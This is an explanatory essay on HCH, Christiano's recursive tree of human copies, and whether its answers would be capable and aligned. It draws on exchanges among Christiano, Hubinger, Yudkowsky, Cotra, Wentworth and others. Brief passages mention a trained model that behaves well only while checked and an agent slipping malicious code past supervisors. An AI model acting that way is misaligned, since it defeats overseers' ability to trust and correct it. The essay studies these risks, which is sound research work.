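# Whether a perfectly run HCH would give aligned and safe answers

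## What HCH is, and what running it perfectly leaves out

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. A person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on, forming a tree. The answer at the top stands in for what the person would conclude after thinking the question through. Some proposals for safe AI train a system to reproduce the tree's answers. A system that did this perfectly would also have the tree's flaws, so it makes sense to ask whether those answers are good before asking how closely a machine can match them.

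*Humans Consulting HCH* (Paul Christiano, 2018), first posted in January 2016, defines HCH through a man called Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. The definition is deliberately circular. Christiano called it the best way he then knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, and added that it had plenty of problems.

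Before HCH had its name, Christiano described the idea in *Implementing our considered judgment*. He imagined spending a few days on a question with all the normal tools (programs, experiments, a friend to talk to), plus an oracle that immediately returns his considered judgment about any other question, meaning whatever he would have written down after spending the same few days on it with the same oracle. If J is the oracle, a function from questions to answers, and R(J) is the function that gives the answer he reaches on each question using J, then R(J) should be at least as good as J, since he can call J as often as he likes and add work of his own. J captures his considered judgment when J = R(J), that is, when further reflection with the oracle's help changes nothing. HCH is the same equation with Hugh in Christiano's place.

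### One question, three levels

Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide up thinking, shows how HCH works with a multiplication problem in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. A person, H, has 15 minutes to work out 351 × 5,019. Here is one way the tree could go. Each row is a node, which is one copy of H with one question and a short, fixed time to answer it.

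| Level | Question | What the copy does | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 351 × 5,019 | Asks for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, then adds both to 5,019 | 1,761,669 |
| 2 | 300 × 5,019 | Asks for 3 × 5,019, then appends two zeros | 1,505,700 |
| 2 | 50 × 5,019 | Asks for 5 × 5,019, then appends one zero | 250,950 |
| 3 | 3 × 5,019 | Works it out alone | 15,057 |
| 3 | 5 × 5,019 | Works it out alone | 25,095 |

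The copy multiplying 3 by 5,019 doesn't know that its work is part of 351 × 5,019, and it doesn't need to. Suppose the copy above it drops a zero and reports 150,570 instead of 1,505,700. A copy at the top that trusts this result will return 406,539, but one that first estimates 350 × 5,000 will see that something has gone wrong. Ought makes the general point that a mistake at the top spoils the answer, and that a mistake lower down does too unless the people using the result are careful.

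Replies seem instant to the asker. If they took real time, the entire tree would have to finish its work within the top copy's 15 minutes, which would defeat the purpose of having a tree. In a comment on Christiano's post, Rafael Harth describes this assumption as freezing time for each person until the copies below have finished.

Harth also observes that HCH is a family of schemes, with the choice of human and the time per person as its parameters. H can be a team or a procedure instead of a lone person. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes each box as containing an assistant that is "corrigible", meaning roughly honest, cooperative and keen to have its mistakes found. The remaining parameters are the number of subquestions each copy may ask and the depth of the tree, both unlimited in the original. Ought's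 finite version gives the top copy a budget of calls to share among the copies she consults, and HCH is the limiting case where the budget has no bound.

A commenter called cousin_it asked Christiano what he would expect from a tree with one day per person, ten queries each and ten levels. Counting the top person as the first level, the tree would contain about 1.1 billion copies doing three million years of work. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to start without calculus and arrive at general relativity, at least with the extended kind of message described below, though he said it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that a day isn't enough to get fluent in calculus and asked what a typical day inside the tree would look like, but the exchange ends there.

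### Weak and strong HCH

In the multiplication example, the copies exchange plain questions and answers. This is weak HCH, in which everything a copy knows about the task must fit in a message it can read in its allotted time. Ought gives the example of sorting a list of a million entries, which is too long for even the first copy to read in that time.

Strong HCH, Christiano's extended version, lets messages between copies include pointers. A pointer is a label that stands for a piece of data, which the recipient can open or pass along unopened. A copy that has to summarise a book can receive its first few sentences and a pointer to the rest. Pointers can also refer to running copies, so a copy can ask a follow-up question of another copy it consulted earlier. It gets back a reply and a pointer to that copy's new state. The old state remains available, so the asker can return to it and try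 a different question.

Zhu describes the extension differently, as copies who talk to one another directly and can read and write a shared memory. On either description, the tree can in principle carry out any computation, given patient enough copies. But the two descriptions are not fully equivalent. Ought deliberately makes its data unchangeable, so that a copy's job stays simple (return whatever most helps the copy that asked) and no one can affect a distant part of the tree except through the chain of people in between. A shared memory loses these benefits. Zhu also reports that most people mean weak HCH when they write "HCH", while Christiano means strong HCH, so some disagreements about what HCH can do may be about which version is meant.

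### How the recursion ends, and when it doesn't

If Hugh responds to a question by putting it to the machine, the perfectly imitated Hugh inside does the same, and so does the next one down. In a comment on Christiano's post, Richard Kennaway asked where anyone does any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, answered that it depends on Hugh's policy. If Hugh passes on every question unchanged, the result is an infinite chain of Hughs who do no work. But he can answer the questions he is able to answer and split up only the rest. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that three lemmas would settle it and ask for each separately. The copy working on a lemma may need further lemmas, and this continues until a copy gets one he can prove immediately. Copies can also pass down the chain of questions so far, which lets a later copy notice that it is going in circles, and they can report back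 that they made no progress. The bottom copy can act differently from the top one, though they are identical, because it receives different messages.

H's behaviour determines every answer in the tree as long as the questions are well-founded, meaning that no chain of subquestions goes on forever. Copies at the bottom consult nobody, so their answers depend only on H. The answers one level up depend on H and on those replies, and so on to the top. A hard limit on depth guarantees that every chain ends, but the bottom copies must then answer whatever reaches them, even if they aren't ready to.

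Even without well-founded questions, the equation J = R(J) has a solution if the oracle may answer at random. Christiano derives this from Brouwer's fixed point theorem. For a yes/no question, let p be the probability that the oracle replies yes. If H asks the oracle the same question he received and reports the opposite, then p = 1 − p, and the only solution is p = 1/2. If H instead repeats the oracle's answer, the equation is p = p, which every value of p solves, and the theorem doesn't determine which one you get.

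Christiano works through a less contrived case, chess, in *Implementing our considered judgment*. Asked whether White wins from some position, H goes through White's moves and asks the oracle about the position after each. He judges checkmates himself. If every line of play ends, every answer is correct by induction. But positions in chess can repeat, and if H overlooks this, a loop of positions can take any value, even though the correct verdict is a draw.

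A wrong verdict in a chess game is harmless, but cousin_it thought of a worse case, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer, whatever the question was. If every copy receives this answer and therefore returns it, the equation holds. The equation would also hold if HCH were irrationally convinced that God exists and that the proof cannot be communicated. Christiano accepted the point. He replied that if the queries aren't well-founded, a whole class of solutions fits the definition, and somebody has to do the work of ruling out any bad ones. He would not count on a method "magically finding the answer".

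Christiano had already described the same problem in the earlier essay, as a "virus V". There he judged the extreme case unlikely, because H can answer some questions directly and would hardly reply to those with V, and because it isn't clear that any text has such power over a reader. That seems right for a text that must take over the answers to every question at once. His reasons are less reassuring for partial versions, and he thought surprising and harmful answers more plausible once H starts searching by brute force or asking circular questions. The copy of *Implementing our considered judgment* on Arbital, a site of explanatory articles, includes an example. H looks for the best X, finds a decent candidate, and then asks the oracle his original question, "What is the best X?" If the reply beats his candidate, he adopts it. Any chance of hitting on the best X now makes it the stable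 answer, so the loop gives the result of an enormous search without H having to carry it out. But the loop finds the X that H *judges* best when he sees it, which could be a persuasive fake. Christiano called the approach dangerous, and if careful scrutiny of each step could not catch such failures, he would fall back on asking only well-founded questions.

That fallback removes answers that exist only because they sustain themselves, but not bad answers that a copy deep in the tree produces honestly and the copies above it then believe.

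### What imitative amplification aims at

Nobody can run HCH, so nobody can train a model on its answers. Christiano makes a similar point in Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, where he notes that we have no way to give a learning system feedback from HCH itself. Imitative amplification is a way around this problem. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger (2020) writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Developers train M to imitate Amp(M). The improved M makes the human who consults it more capable, which gives M a better target to imitate. If repeating this cycle eventually stops changing M, then M answers just as a human with access to M would, which is Christiano's definition of HCH. Hubinger says this holds only in the limit of unlimited data, an infinitely large model and endless training. Other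 forms of iterated amplification have different targets. Zhu stresses that Christiano's own plans at the time relied heavily on reinforcement learning (training by reward), and that the resulting agents need not think like an HCH at all. Conclusions about HCH therefore apply most directly to the imitative form.

Assuming that HCH runs perfectly sets aside three large problems. The first is imperfect imitation. Christiano points out that a predictor could be right about 99.999% of random questions and still be useless, since nearly all random questions are gibberish and it could fail on every one that makes sense. The second is that training might produce a model with its own goals, which behaves well only while someone is checking. Hubinger classes this as a problem of "inner alignment", separate from "outer alignment", which concerns whether we would like a model that did pursue its training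 target. For imitative amplification, he concludes that the outer question is whether HCH is aligned. The third problem is the resources HCH would need, including those three million years.

A perfectly run HCH still has the limits of H, the human it copies. If H has never seen a measurement of the mass of Mars, a billion copies of H won't know it either, and every copy shares H's blind spots. Each copy still has only a short time to work, and the copies are still arranged in a tree, where anything that won't fit into a message is lost to the next person. Hubinger raises the possibility that some hard problems need flashes of insight that trees of people cannot reproduce. If so, imitative amplification will not solve those problems, however good the imitation.

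### Three questions about the ideal

Whether HCH "works" can mean whether it can solve hard problems, whether it is aligned with H in the sense of trying to do what H would want, or whether the user who asked a question can rely on the answer. HCH can meet one of these standards and fail another. Christiano remarks that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, so a tree built from that child might be aligned with the child and still give useless answers. A tree whose members refuse everything except arithmetic would be safe but no help with general relativity. Christiano noted in 2016 that a cautious H makes the system weaker but more likely to serve H's interests, and he did not claim to know whether a prudent person could make it both capable and aligned. Even a capable and aligned system would not guarantee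 the user a reliable answer, since the user may not be H and wanted an answer to one particular question.

Critics have an objection to each. Hard thinking may not split into short pieces for people who each see little of the whole, in which case HCH is incompetent at any size. A tree of well-meaning people may do things that none of them would want, either because nobody sees the combined effect of their work or because a message that turns one copy against its task spreads to other copies and turns them too. A tree entirely faithful to H may tell the user whatever H thinks is most worth saying, which may not answer the question.

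## The case that HCH matches a person thinking carefully for a long time

Supporters of HCH defend it with claims of three different strengths. Christiano offers it as the best available definition of what a person would conclude after reflection. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, assumes only that a large team of copies could be as capable as an expert. The least demanding position relies on teams of weak agents being able to compete with a stronger one, and involves no claim about HCH's answers. An argument that refutes Christiano's claim may not refute the other two.

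### HCH as a definition of good judgment

The word "precisely" limits Christiano's claim about enlightened judgment to accounts exact enough to serve as a target. He says he knows of none better than HCH among these, though anyone can give a looser account that sounds better. Finding faults in HCH therefore doesn't refute him unless the critic also has a better account that is equally exact.

The best-known rival is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. CEV defines what people want as what they would want if they knew more, had time to consider every option, and understood their own minds well enough to catch their biases. Adam Shimi, who has studied HCH using philosophy of science, compared the two in 2021. CEV has its good properties by definition, so nobody needs to argue that it takes the relevant facts into account,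 but it doesn't describe a procedure anyone could build. HCH does specify who receives which question and whom they may consult, but its supporters have to argue for every good property they think the result has. They can't argue that it has all the information that CEV's better-informed person would have, because a tree of copies has no facts about the world that H lacks.

Nobody has an example of enlightened judgment to compare with HCH's answers, so Shimi proposes checking HCH against two firm intuitions. An enlightened judgment should draw on many perspectives, and it shouldn't change unless new information arrives. HCH meets the second condition by construction, since J = R(J) means that another round of reflection changes nothing. The brainwashing answer that cousin_it worried about also meets it, so stability is a poor guide to quality. How well HCH meets the first condition depends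 on H, who has to think of the other perspectives and ask copies of himself to adopt them.

Christiano hoped that practical versions of HCH would agree with the person's enlightened judgment, and he suggested using HCH itself to judge whether they did. This risks circularity, because HCH cannot fall short of a standard that it sets. To test the standard, we need to compare HCH with something outside it, and the usual choice is one person thinking about the question for a very long time.

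### The 2021 exchange

That comparison was challenged directly in the discussion of Ajeya Cotra's essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra, who then worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wanted researchers to practise supervising models that know more than their supervisors. She proposed "sandwiching", which places a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. The researchers try to help the less capable group match the judgments of the more capable one. For instance, people who can't code would try to train a coding model to the standard it reaches with feedback from expert engineers. The essay lists four kinds of help they might need: splitting up the problem among many people, as in HCH; models that assist the supervisors; models that explain themselves in simpler terms; and better training for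 the supervisors.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the sandwiching problem was old and hard. A business owner knows what she wants from a contract and her lawyer knows the law, but neither knows both. An owner who is also a legal expert will usually get a much better contract than the two of them together, even though businesses have had centuries to close that gap. Wentworth gave an 80% chance that nobody could solve the problem across many domains without major conceptual progress. Cotra replied that few people had worked on it, and that nobody knew whether it was pretty easy or very hard.

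Shah suggested giving the owner more time. If she could study the relevant law for a year, she would do as well as the expert. A year per contract is too expensive in ordinary business, but he hoped that iterated amplification could deliver the same benefit. Wentworth objected that iterated amplification adds people and doesn't give any one person more time. Shah admitted that he had been speaking loosely, and explained that he finds it easier to think in steps:

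1. What are the benefits of a person thinking for a long time?
2. Does HCH get the same benefits?
3. Does iterated amplification get the same benefits as HCH?

The third step concerns approximation error, so the case for the ideal depends on the second. In the contract example, the question is whether 2^100 copies of the owner, none of them a lawyer, could draft a contract as well as an owner with legal training. That is about 10^30 copies, a billion trillion times as many as in the ten-level tree that cousin_it asked about.

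Wentworth asked where this idea came from, because he saw no reason to expect HCH to do "anything remotely similar" to long thinking. He described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy, in which the total thinking time may be long but nobody thinks for long. Shah answered that the comparison doesn't need to be literally true. In his view, the safety argument requires that a large team of non-experts could together be as capable as an expert, and the picture of one long-lived thinker mostly serves to make this plausible. Wentworth found that more sensible but complained that the usual phrasing suggests a structural equivalence, which he and Shah agreed doesn't exist.

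Given this concession, the claim that HCH matches a person thinking for a long time can only be about results. The tree's structure doesn't guarantee that the results will match, so someone has to show that this is plausible for particular kinds of task.

### Buying a house

Cotra gave an example of a task where it does seem plausible. She is deciding where to buy a house. She would consider hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and she cares about dozens of features, such as safety, walkability and price per square foot. Say there are 200 cities with 30 neighbourhoods each, and 20 features. She would then have 120,000 things to check. If each check takes an hour and she works 2,000 hours a year, she will need 60 years.

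If she had clones, she could divide the search among them. Each of 120,000 clones would spend an hour checking one feature of one neighbourhood. Another 6,000 would each read the 20 reports on a single neighbourhood and judge it overall. Clones would then run a knockout tournament, comparing two neighbourhoods at a time and passing on the better one, until one was left after 5,999 comparisons in 13 rounds. No clone would work for more than about an hour, and the result should be close to what the 60-year search would have found.

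The example works because Cotra knows at the start what she cares about, a clone can check one feature without knowing about the others, and one person can easily read 20 short reports. Real house-hunters often change their minds about what matters. After 50 viewings, a buyer may have learned that she can't stand traffic noise, and she will reconsider the first house she saw. A clone who has visited one street to check its walkability lacks that experience. The tree can make a second pass with a better list of features, but only if some clone realises that the list needs changing. The tournament also assumes consistent preferences. If Cotra prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the winner depends on which houses are compared first.

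Wentworth summed up the example as an assumption that problems factor, meaning that they split into parts that people can handle separately. Cotra agreed, but she meant that, for a larger safety plan, the question "How good is the AI's proposed action?" has to split into manageable parts. This is a weaker requirement than splitting every hard problem, because judging a plan is often easier than coming up with it. A proposed bridge design, for example, already has its parts laid out for inspection.

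Another participant, Raymond Arnold, understood the hope to be that a big chain of people, each thinking for a short time, would divide up the work well enough to be comparable to one person thinking for a long time. Christiano confirmed this. He said you can think of HCH that way if all goes well, but "We don't know if all will go well." So although Christiano made the strong claim, he treats the match with long thinking as a hope to be tested.

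Shah's version is easier to defend, but it might not be enough. An expert-level team would pass Cotra's sandwiching test, where experts are available to check the results. But Cotra also discusses eventually supervising models that are more capable than nearly all humans in nearly all domains. A team that stopped improving at the level of a good lawyer would be no use for supervising a model far better than any lawyer. To supervise such models, the tree has to keep improving as it grows, well past the point where human experts could confirm the improvement.

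### A limit made only of people

Shah's claim is about ability, and a capable team might still work towards something H wouldn't want. Hubinger gives the main argument against this. He says that the limit of imitative amplification consists only of people, and that the developers can control what those people do. The developers should therefore be able to ensure that all of the system's optimisation power (its ability to steer towards particular results) comes from the people and not from another process, such as ideas competing to spread. In an earlier post, from 2020, he wrote that HCH is "just a bunch of humans after all". He sees a strong case that the group is aligned if their instructions rule out a few dangerous practices, such as running arbitrary programs.

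This argument is most persuasive as a comparison with other training methods. In approval-based amplification, developers reward a model according to how much a person consulting that model approves of its answer. Hubinger points out that perfect training would produce a tree in which people alternate with models trying to win their approval, not the answers that HCH would most approve of, and people's approval is easy to game. He has a similar worry about debate, where two models argue in front of a human judge. Some falsehoods are easier to argue for than the truth, and nobody knows what perfect play would look like when each move is a piece of text designed to persuade a person. With HCH, we at least know that the perfectly trained system is a tree of people, and we have some idea of how people behave.

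Hubinger uses "aligned" to mean trying to do what we want, and he says that HCH wouldn't count as aligned if the word ruled out honest mistakes. He also thinks an HCH made from real people with careful instructions is more likely to be too weak than to be misaligned, and he accepts that there are many valid reasons to doubt its ability. Shah hopes for a tree as capable as an expert, while Hubinger is confident in a tree whose instructions keep it safe, and those instructions may stop it from reaching the expert's level.

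Hubinger adds in his overview that much depends on which people are in the tree and what policy they follow, and that they could carry out a misaligned policy by accident or on purpose. A commenter on the earlier post wasn't reassured by the word "humans", because human society is also a bunch of humans and often does things that no single intelligent person would decide on.

The comparison with society is a little unfair to HCH. Many of a society's worst outcomes come from people who want different things competing with or deceiving one another, and copies of one person have much less reason to do either. In a separate discussion of organisations, another commenter suggested that inefficiency from conflicting interests may be a different sort of problem for HCH from laborious work, since the tree has unlimited labour. But part of the objection still holds, because shared values don't help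 a copy who can't see what the whole tree is doing with her answer.

### What Yudkowsky concedes

Yudkowsky thinks Christiano's overall plan would fail, but in a 2018 critique he wrote that the idea in it he found most interesting was that exact imitation of humans bypasses the usual ways in which reinforcement learning goes wrong. He gave the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It's easy to test whether the program solves the cube, so it's easy to reward an AI for writing one that does. It's much harder to test that the program does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory so that it sends out mobile phone signals. Training by reward selects for passing the test and has no simple way to rule out hidden extras. An exact imitation of a person avoids this problem because it has only the properties that the person already has.

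Yudkowsky accepted that an exact imitation of a person, if one could be built, would be exactly as aligned as the original. He considers Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman reasonably aligned. He would be more or less content for someone to give either of them the keys to the universe, and would expect to get the keys back later. He also said that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos "could do nice things", although it could still go wrong in some ways as a civilisation.

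Christiano replied that exact imitation would solve the problem of hidden extras, but that he didn't think it was feasible and wasn't relying on it. Feasibility doesn't matter for a perfectly run HCH, because every node is an exact copy by definition. The first concession therefore applies fully to each individual node. It doesn't settle whether the tree as a whole is aligned, and Yudkowsky said explicitly that groups don't automatically share the good qualities of their members.

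The second concession applies less directly, because the Christianos in HCH aren't long-lived. As Yudkowsky understood the plan, each simulated person would work for only a day. If each one needed a month, the developers could never collect enough examples to train on. The time limit is a requirement of training, and HCH could just as sensibly be defined with a year per node as with an hour. The year-long version would be much closer to the civilisation that Yudkowsky found promising, but developers could hardly train a model to imitate it, so a training scheme might instead aim at a version where each person has little time.

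### Is long thinking the right standard?

Yudkowsky also asked how far repeated improvement can go when nothing outside the system corrects it. His example was a neural network that plays Go a bit better the longer it runs. You train a second network to jump to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps, let it run for another 200 steps, and repeat. If the original network would have stopped improving at some point however long it ran, this procedure stops improving too, because it never uses scores from actual games. Yudkowsky argued that, in the same way, amplifying a person only works to the extent that the person could already become very smart given unlimited time to think.

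Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting the person think for an arbitrarily long time. He didn't see this as a strong objection, because he expected people, even people who each have only a short time, to converge eventually on good enough answers to the questions we face. On this view, the case for HCH needs to show both that the tree gets close to what the person would conclude after thinking that long and that those conclusions are good enough.

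A participant in a 2023 discussion questioned whether HCH is a good target for AI. The participant wrote that people are overconfident about almost everything, including ethics, and that most professional decision theorists seem to favour a mistaken theory. If HCH did turn out to be a good target, the participant asked, how would a future historian explain its success, given how badly people reason? This is a fair question to put to Christiano, because specialists have spent whole careers on some of these subjects without settling them. If more time doesn't cure their errors, an HCH that perfectly matched long thinking would reproduce those errors.

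A person who thinks for a very long time may not be safe either. In the 2021 exchange, Christiano remarked that it isn't really clear what "a human thinking 10,000 years" means, and that HCH is one way to define it. He said that we tend to presume the long-lived thinker would be aligned, but that this doesn't follow automatically for HCH or for a person who really lived for 10,000 years. Such a person might go mad, or come to care about things that would have horrified them at the start. HCH's nodes finish too soon for this to happen to them, but also too soon to gain the benefits of thinking for that long.

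The good effects of thinking for a long time include learning. A person who spends ten years on mathematics acquires skills that she can't write down in a message, and she remembers what has failed before. In HCH, every copy starts from the same state and stops a short time later. Strong HCH helps with the memory, since a copy can pass on a pointer to a whole library of notes, but the recipient still has to understand them in the time available. cousin_it made this point by remarking that a day isn't enough to get fluent in calculus.

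One remedy is to train H before copying him. Hubinger notes that only the sort of person whose answers the developers would actually collect needs to be able to break down hard tasks, not an arbitrary person with no training. If H already knows calculus, so does every node. This works for any skill that someone has already mastered, but not for new fields, where the skills don't exist yet and a long-lived thinker would have to develop them along the way.

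### A freeze-frame of a thinker

In 2020, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, compared HCH with logical induction, a formal theory of thinking over time. Logical induction describes how to assign probabilities to claims whose truth you could in principle calculate but haven't yet, and how to revise those probabilities as you calculate more. It works like a betting market in which many simple strategies, called traders, bet on the claims. The market's prices serve as the probabilities, and traders who do well gain influence. The prices count as rational if no trader can exploit them too much over time.

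Demski connects this to HCH by treating HCH as a person who consults a bounded reflective oracle. Such an oracle can answer questions about computations that themselves consult the oracle, within limits on how long each computation runs and how large the tree of calls can grow. He then uses the same kind of oracle to run a market, so that each trader can ask for the market's own opinion when forming a bet. On any single day, the market already consults itself as HCH does. The next day, it gets feedback on some of its earlier answers and gives more weight to the traders who did well.

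In this picture, the whole HCH tree, however large, amounts to a single moment of thought by a fixed person, while long thinking would be a succession of such moments, with the person learning from the earlier ones. Demski argues that this further kind of improvement is needed because being the person in HCH is hard. H doesn't automatically know the best way to use the tree on every question, and he has no way to get better at it within HCH.

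HCH also lacks a guarantee that logical induction has. A logical inductor provably trusts its future opinions more than its present ones, so by its own standards further thought is an improvement. No comparable theorem shows that H should trust a deeper tree over a shallower one. One can start with a person consulting a copy, then let that copy consult another, and so on up to HCH, and hope that each step deserves trust. Demski suggests a strong assumption about real people that might make this provable, namely that as they deliberate they eventually notice and repair any inconsistency that an efficient bettor could exploit for a sure profit.

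Logical induction still doesn't replace HCH. Building HCH only requires copying how a person answers questions. Extending a person's thinking through logical induction would require knowing how their beliefs work internally, and Demski said he didn't know how to define such an extension for a human. Christiano's original claim therefore remains plausible, because logical induction has better guarantees but doesn't yet specify any person's judgment.

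A commenter contrasted deliberation with trial and error. Trial and error works eventually, but it optimises for whatever standard you use to score it, and it can give power to strategies with aims of their own. Deliberation can keep to the aims of the person who started it, but, in the commenter's words, "who knows if it works". Demski replied that the distinction isn't so sharp, because careful deliberation also involves weighing rival hypotheses against the evidence. A person who thinks for a long time uses both deliberation and trial and error. The copies in HCH can test ideas within a single question, but H doesn't carry over anything learned from one question to the next.

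### Plans that don't need HCH to be good

Some supporters of related methods don't rely on any of these comparisons. In 2021 Cotra thought it pretty likely that Christiano's goal was impossible, because he wanted an argument in advance that a method would be safe and assumed the worst of any method without one. She thought a less strict approach that depended on how real models behaved could work fine. Hubinger agreed that Christiano's goal was probably unachievable, and called this one of his biggest disagreements with him. In 2022 Cotra said she was still fairly optimistic about sandwiching.

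The least demanding claim comes from a 2023 thread about OpenAI's announcement of its Superalignment project, which aimed to build an AI that could do alignment research. Jan Leike, who co-led the project, favoured recursive reward modelling, in which each generation of AI assistants helps people evaluate the work of the next. Christiano commented that Leike's argument for safety was quite different from the argument for iterated amplification. He wrote that Leike's argument "doesn't depend on goodness of HCH" and relies instead on claims about the balance between offence and defence when teams of weak agents face strong ones.

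This was Christiano's description of someone else's plan. When the participant who had asked about human unreliability wanted to know what it meant, Leike said he wasn't entirely sure. He then gave his own version of the question, which is whether a smart agent could slip something malicious, such as a piece of code, past a motivated human supervisor helped by a similarly smart AI. In this version the helper is about as capable as the attacker, so the supervisor doesn't need to combine many weaker minds into a stronger one, but she does need a reason to trust the helper.

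Leike said there had never been good reason to believe iterated amplification, debate or recursive reward modelling would scale indefinitely, but he didn't expect this to be a big obstacle for a while on the tasks he cared about most, such as alignment research. Christiano thought indefinite scaling was unlikely without major conceptual progress, which he was working towards, but he had so far seen little sign of a practical problem for only modestly superhuman systems. The participant replied that AI companies should have much stronger theoretical foundations before relying on such plans, rather than leaving sceptics to show that they fail.

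A later commenter defended iterated amplification by induction, arguing that an aligned model helps people align a slightly more capable successor, which then helps with the next one. The commenter cited Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, as the starting point. The evidence for the step from one model to the next was a sandwiching experiment in which non-experts and AI helpers with some expertise successfully supervised a stronger, misaligned model. If the step holds at every level of ability, the quality of HCH hardly matters. But an experiment at one level can't show that it does, and the step is most likely to fail where no expert can check the result. At those levels, supervisors can only examine the model's work a piece at a time, so they could miss flaws that don't show up in the individual pieces.

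## Whether hard thinking can be split into short pieces

A copy in HCH who gets a question too hard to answer in the time allowed has to divide it and pass the parts to other copies. HCH can therefore solve hard problems only if some version of factored cognition is true. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can do hard thinking in small pieces, with each person seeing little of the whole. In a comment on Christiano's post, Harth wrote that it is unclear whether any person's HCH would answer questions at a superhuman level if each copy had an hour, and that this depends on the hypothesis.

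We can make the factored cognition hypothesis exact by ranking questions by how much help H needs. A question has rank 0 if H can answer it well alone in the time allowed. It has rank 1 if H can answer it well in the same time but needs to ask rank 0 questions, rank 2 if H also needs to ask rank 1 questions, and so on. The hypothesis is then that every question we care about has some rank. For example, if H can only multiply by one digit at a time, 3 × 5,019 has rank 0, 300 × 5,019 has rank 1, and 351 × 5,019 has rank 2.

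To answer a question by splitting it, H has to find a good division before time runs out, put each part into a message that a copy can understand, and combine the replies without having done the work behind them. HCH can't answer the question if H would never think of a good division, even if one exists.

Wentworth accepts that many problems can be divided. Production lines divide up manufacturing, and so do competitive markets with many interchangeable products. But he objects that a plan to align AI by this method has to divide every subproblem of alignment, and then every subproblem of those. If people can't divide one of these without missing something crucial, the plan fails. He is more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that involves the real world. Mathematics may be easier to divide because a lemma states exactly what the rest of the proof needs from it, so the person proving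 it can ignore everything else.

As an invented example of how demanding this is, suppose a plan has 1,000 necessary subproblems, and each has a 99% chance of dividing well, independently of the others. The chance that all of them divide well is about 0.004%. If each has a 99.9% chance, it rises to 37%. But an indivisible subproblem only makes the plan fail if it is too big for one copy and there is no way around it. If every subproblem in the 99% case had a second, independent route with the same odds, the plan would succeed about 90% of the time. HCH has enough labour to try any number of routes, but independent ones are harder to find because all the copies tend to miss the same things.

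### Inventing what nobody has time to learn

In his 2018 critique, Yudkowsky proposed a test case in which each agent lives for one day. The agents start out knowing arithmetic and are smart enough to understand algebra by the evening. A system made of them has to invent Hessian-free optimization. This method trains neural networks by using the curvature of the error to choose each step, without writing out the Hessian, the enormous table of second derivatives that describes this curvature.

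He admitted that Hessian-free optimization was already out of fashion, but he picked it because it has no simple everyday metaphor. Someone who has never studied calculus can get a feel for second derivatives by thinking about acceleration. He knew of no similar metaphor that would let such a person use Hessian-free optimization in an engineering design, and he thought that even if one existed, someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it. He also ruled out having the agents carry out, step by step, a program for an intelligent machine that none of them understands. Doing that would raise a separate question about whose aims the result would serve.

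Christiano came to the opposite view of almost the same situation. He guessed that cousin_it's ten-level tree, where each person works for a day and pointers are allowed, could start without calculus and arrive at general relativity. That tree has about 1.1 billion nodes, which adds up to 3 million person-years of work.

A copy can read one reply before asking the next question, so later parts of the tree can build on what earlier parts found. In the extreme case, the tree resembles a queue of 1.1 billion people, each of whom continues where the last one stopped. That provides plenty of labour and plenty of time for ideas to develop. But each person has only a day, and it is doubtful whether they can absorb enough of the earlier work in that time and still make some progress. cousin_it doubted that they could, and he asked for a description of a typical day in the tree but never got one.

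We can fill in a small part of such a day. Suppose a copy who knows algebra is asked how steep the curve y = x² is at a given point. The copy compares x with a slightly larger value, x + h. The height changes by (x + h)² − x², which is 2xh + h². Dividing by h gives an average steepness of 2x + h, which approaches 2x as h shrinks to zero. This takes an hour or less. Other copies can do the same for x³ and x⁴, another can spot the pattern, and later copies can apply the resulting rule in a minute without rediscovering it. Pointers let a copy use a library of such rules without reading all of it.

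The example skips the hard part, deciding to ask about steepness in the first place. A copy high in the tree who has never thought about rates of change must decide that they matter for gravity, and then that curved space does too. Physicists make such choices after years of practice. Christiano's guess is right only if the copies can write up each advance so that a newcomer can use it within a few hours, and the newcomer can then judge what to ask next. The first requirement is plausible for much of mathematics, where people use theorems they couldn't prove. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about the second, and neither gave much of an argument.

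Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that they should run the experiment. He thought amplification could do things that seemed to him even harder than inventing Hessian-free optimization, but he wasn't sure what Yudkowsky would count as harder. He described their dispute as being about whether cognitive work can be decomposed, and hoped to find simple, concrete tasks on which they would predict different results.

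Yudkowsky's version of the problem is harder than the one a perfectly run HCH faces. He assumed agents less capable than an average person, because he understood that realistic training would start with such agents, and he wasn't sure that a system of people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel. This worry applies to the early stages of training. In a perfectly run HCH, H can already know calculus, so the only remaining difficulty is with theories that nobody has developed yet.

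### Skills that people can use but can't take apart

Some abilities are also hard to divide because the people who have them can't describe all the steps. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety and decision theory, gave the example of translation. Someone who has seen a great many English phrases alongside their French translations learns to translate new phrases, but can't break that ability into steps for other people to carry out.

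Christiano accepted this, and proposed breaking such tasks down anyway and giving up the abilities lost in the process. No translator would look at the whole sentence, and the translation would be worse. After enough rounds of breaking tasks down, the system might not know French at all and could only recommend something like consulting a dictionary. He called the result an "impoverished overseer" and described it as a person who can respond only to the billion most common queries.

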